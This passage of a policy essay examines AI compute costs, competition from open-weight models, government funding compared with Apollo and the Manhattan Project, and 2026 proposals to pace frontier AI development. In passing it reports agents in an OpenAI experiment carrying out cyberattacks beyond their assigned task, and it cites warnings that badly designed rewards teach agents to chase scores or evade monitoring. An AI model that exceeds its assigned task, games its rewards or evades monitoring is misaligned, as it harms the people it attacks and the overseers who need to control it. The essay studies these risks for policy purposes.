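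Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion under its computing contracts in the year to September 2027 alone, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and its competitors are also adding capacity. If the new capacity arrives before there are enough customers to use it, every developer will have idle chips and a reason to cut prices. Anthropic warns investors that its margins may shrink in this way.

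Customers also pay for quality where mistakes are expensive. If a failed attempt wastes $100 of a professional's time, a model that succeeds 65% of the time instead of 60% saves an average of $5 per attempt. That is about three times the price gap between a four-cent model and a $1.60 one. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

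But this advantage covers only part of the market. Thezvi writes that Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5 but is not appreciably better for most purposes. Buyers have no reason to pay for a better model once a cheap one does a routine task well enough. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, eight of the top ten models by tokens processed in August 2026 were open-weight. Closed developers collected 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, though their share may have fallen since.

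Evidence of lock-in is weaker. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers spend roughly nine times as much as they did a year earlier. They evidently like the product, but might still leave if a rival overtook it. Zvi links the slower third quarter partly to users' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, which suggests customers do switch. Large companies have more reason to stay with closed models, because with an open one they must often handle security, updates and legal compliance themselves.

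The 2026 figures are evidence against Jones's limit at the scale of spending he first proposed, but they don't rule it out at the scale where he expected it. Suppose a developer keeps 66 cents of each dollar of sales for three months, then loses its whole margin when an open-weight model catches up. It would need $1.5 billion of sales in those three months to recover the cost of a $1 billion model. Anthropic sold that much about every eight days in the third quarter. A $1 trillion model would need $1.5 trillion of sales in three months, about 90 times what Anthropic sold that quarter.

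## Government funding and government limits

Jones thought governments could pay for a $1 trillion model if private investors would not, and he cited the Apollo moon programme as evidence that public spending can reach that scale. Governments have since funded AI, but mostly to help private companies build, and they have spent far less than those companies. In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began to call for limits on their own progress, a response to capable models that Jones had not considered.

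### Apollo and the Manhattan Project at today's scale

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones did not explain his $1 trillion figure for Apollo, and the estimate depends heavily on the method. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier reconstructed the programme's yearly costs from budget documents and found that they totalled $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973. That is $309 billion in 2025 dollars after adjusting for inflation, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* But the US economy has grown much faster than prices, so this figure understates how large a commitment Apollo was.

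To measure the commitment, Dreier calculates how much a recent government would have to spend to take up the same share of the economy:

equivalent cost = (sum of each year's spending / that year's GDP) × recent GDP

The shares add up to about 3% of one year's GDP, or $641 billion in 2019. A later spreadsheet, Dreier's *Project Apollo 1960*, gives $655 billion for 2020, or $717 billion including the preparatory Gemini flights and robotic probes. Jones's figure was therefore 40–50% too high when he wrote it. US GDP has since risen to about $32 trillion, so the equivalent cost is now close to $1 trillion.

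*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for the US Congress, found that annual spending on Apollo and on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, each peaked at 0.4% of GDP. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion over five years. The US economy produced about $220 billion a year towards the end of the war, so the whole project cost roughly 1% of one year's output.

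| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Same share of 2026 GDP | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| Yearly shares added together | About 1% | About 3% |
| Same total at 2026 GDP | About $0.3 trillion | About $1 trillion |

Jones's comparison therefore works only for Apollo's total spending over all 14 years. At Apollo's peak rate, a government would need almost eight years to spend $1 trillion, and the first chips it bought would wear out before the last ones arrived. Spending $1 trillion in one year would take about eight times Apollo's peak share of GDP.

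Private companies have already far exceeded that peak. The four largest builders may spend $740 billion in 2026, which is 2.3% of US GDP and nearly six times either project's peak share, although some of the building is abroad.

### What governments have committed

Governments often announce public money together with private money they hope to attract. The table separates the two for some of the largest programmes announced by the end of 2025.

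| Kind of support | Programme | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | US CHIPS Act, for chip factories, 2022 | $39 billion |
| Equity | US government's stake of about 10% in Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion, from grants already awarded |
| Equity | Third phase of China's chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) |
| Equity | China's national AI fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) |
| Loan | US Department of Energy, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, 2025 | $1 billion |
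| Procurement | US defence contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, 2025 | Up to $200 million each |
| Mixed public and private target | European Union's InvestAI, 2025 | €200 billion, of which €50 billion is public |
| Private money announced at the White House | Stargate data centres, 2025 | $500 billion over four years |

Public funding totals about $150 billion, counting the Intel grants once and leaving out Stargate and the private part of InvestAI. The total also leaves out tax credits, which are a large part of American support for chipmakers. Governments will pay the $150 billion out over several years, and it is about a fifth of what the four companies may spend in 2026. Much of it goes to factories that make chips for phones and cars as well as AI.

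The Genesis Mission is less like the Apollo programme than it sounds. President Trump's order of November 2025 told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers could use AI on them. An executive order can't appropriate money, so the programme depends on Congress for funding. It aims to apply AI to science and relies on private companies' models and chips.

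InvestAI includes a €20 billion fund for what the European Commission calls gigafactories, large data centres for training models. The fund would pay for about 40 training runs at Grok 4's cost if Europe already had the chips, but building the data centres costs far more than using them for one run. Companies and investors have pledged the remaining €150 billion, some of which they might have spent anyway.

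The Gulf states invest in AI through sovereign funds, which manage national savings. Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI and was one of Stargate's first backers. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns the AI company Humain. Most of this government money buys stakes in companies that also raise money from private investors. Gulf governments also hope to attract data centres, so they may accept lower returns than other shareholders.

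### Why governments have not taken over

Jones expected governments to step in where private funding stopped, but it has not stopped. A government that took over the work of the four largest builders would need up to $740 billion a year, roughly a tenth of US federal spending, compared with 2.2% for Apollo at its peak.

Government programmes on this scale also suit some goals better than others. Stine compares the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme with American energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s, which never received more than 0.1% of GDP in a year. Manhattan and Apollo each had a single goal, a feared rival and one main customer, the government. Energy research had several competing goals, and its products had to succeed in the market. AI has a feared rival, but otherwise it looks more like energy research, because its customers are mostly private and nobody has defined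 an achievement that would complete the project.

Even Apollo relied on private industry. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that NASA spent 80–90% of its budget in the 1960s on goods and services from others. Contractors had 36,500 employees on the programme in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew to only 36,000. A modern equivalent for AI would probably pay Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to build what the government wanted.

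If lenders refused to refinance the data centres, a government could buy computing capacity cheaply or guarantee the debt to protect the wider economy. But this support might not last. The US government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large energy projects that companies considered too risky, then closed it in 1986, partly because falling oil prices had weakened the case for it. A fall in the price of computing could similarly weaken the case for a public AI programme just when private investors were leaving.

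Military rivalry could relax budget limits much faster. The Manhattan Project was first estimated to cost about $148 million and ended up costing 15 times as much. Stine recounts that in 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the project without knowing what it was. Governments already connect the strongest AI systems with national security, and a visible Chinese lead could prompt a similar response from the US government.

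A model that clearly outperformed people should easily attract private money, so governments would step in more to control it than to fund it. A government could take a stake, demand a veto over releases, or run the most sensitive work itself. It could also try to stop the next model, a possibility Jones does not discuss.

### The call to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the means to control the pace of AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) explains that they turned to the government because each company might prefer a slower race but would lose ground to the others if it slowed down alone.

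Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the call in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that agents in an OpenAI experiment had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He thought that within 6 to 12 months more capable agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

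Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Some agreements between competitors are legally difficult, so he wanted government support for them.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, but the two governments that mattered most, the United States and China, did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

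China is the hardest practical problem for the plan. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore use up the lead. He would protect it by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing theft and unauthorised distillation of models. These measures also give China a reason to see the plan as an attempt to hold it back.

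### Amodei's proposed law

On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Diario TI summarises in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Leading developers would have to assess a new model's risks when they begin to train it, when they begin to use it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. All leading developers would accept evaluators embedded in their companies.

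The other two principles would limit speed directly. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An expert agency would also set capability thresholds that a developer could pass only with matching safety improvements. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on computing power but doesn't suggest values for them.

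A 90-day wait is about as long as the best open-weight model's lag behind the leading models. A developer would not lose its whole lead by waiting, because it could still sell the new model and do research with older ones. The rule would mainly slow the feedback loop in which better models speed up research. It would be hard to enforce, since safety research and capability research often use the same experiments.

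Anthropic has begun to apply some of the principles. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capability research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. In its October share filing, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The article accepts that the delay is probably real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

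Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Still, a rule that bound every developer could help investors. If each model stayed competitive for six months instead of three, its developer would have twice as long to recover the training cost, though companies outside the rule could take that advantage away.

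Enforcement inside the companies is another weakness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits but asks who would choose the auditors and what would happen after a bad report. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping a separate policy, which suggests that companies can satisfy a legal requirement on paper. He also reports that embedded evaluators have not received the same full access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

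Some politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Supporters argue that nobody should build a system too powerful for people to control, even slowly. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might continue and the world would lose AI's benefits. A ban would also need a definition of superintelligence that regulators could apply before a developer builds it.

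### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Before going beyond each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models do. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system that tries to follow human intentions could escape human control if people no longer understood it.

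OpenAI paused training of its strongest models in September without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar precautions. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of this pause as a reason for common standards.

It proposes basing the limits on pretraining loss, together with other tests. Loss has an advantage over training compute because it also reflects improvements in training methods. If efficiency triples every year, developers under a fixed cap on compute could still increase their effective compute a thousandfold in just over six years. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would also have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Developers can also measure loss before post-training, so they could stop before turning a base model into a capable agent.

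IT之家 reports that Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, said a limit on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because loss leaves out what post-training adds. Developers could also respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals, so the limit might make models less safe. He would rather combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, resident auditors and a delay before developers use new models internally.

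Comparing companies' models by loss per token is also difficult because their tokenizers differ. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 200. If the first model's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and the second's into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Under a limit of 0.85, only the first model's developer would have to stop. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring loss per byte instead. That would solve this problem, but companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

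PYMNTS reports that Pachocki has proposed neither a first limit nor a date. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. There may be little time to settle these questions. OpenAI's models began to solve major mathematical problems at a loss of 0.76, and at the rate measured since February, the loss would fall from that level to 0.70 in less than five months.

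On balance, Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out using loss alone to set a limit. Loss is still useful as an early warning, especially for a company's own successive models, and Kaplan's list of tests would catch much of what loss misses. The two companies disagree more about measurement than about whether some limit is needed.

### International agreements

Also on November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Unlike an agreement among Western companies, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But its declarations are not legally binding, and nations can agree to broad principles more easily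 than to a limit on a particular model. Burnham wants the international principles to come before a dedicated British law, so the compact could delay rules that Britain could enforce by itself.

OpenAI had earlier proposed an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement in which the United States and China would limit training compute, track AI chips and verify each other's compliance. Chips are easier to inspect than software because they are physical objects, and the most powerful training runs need many of them. But governments would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved, or also restrict research, and research restrictions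 are much harder to verify.

### Opposition to data centres

Limits set by American communities are easier to enforce, because a data centre needs land, power and usually a local permit. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had blocked or, in most cases, delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In December 2025 Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills, which they blamed on the industry.

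The residents have reasons to object to a data centre whether or not AI is dangerous. A data centre can raise demand for electricity faster than utilities add supply, and other customers may pay part of the cost through higher prices. It also uses land and often water, and employs few people once construction ends. Developers reply that they pay local taxes and can finance their own power plants, which addresses some of these objections where contracts require it.

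Local opposition is a poorly targeted way to control AI. Opponents treat a data centre that serves office software the same as one that trains the most dangerous model, and a company refused by one county can build in another state or in the Gulf. Developers can also train better models on the chips they already have. Widespread refusals would still raise the cost of computing and lengthen the wait for new capacity, so they could slow the build-out even if Congress never passed a law to control the pace of AI development.
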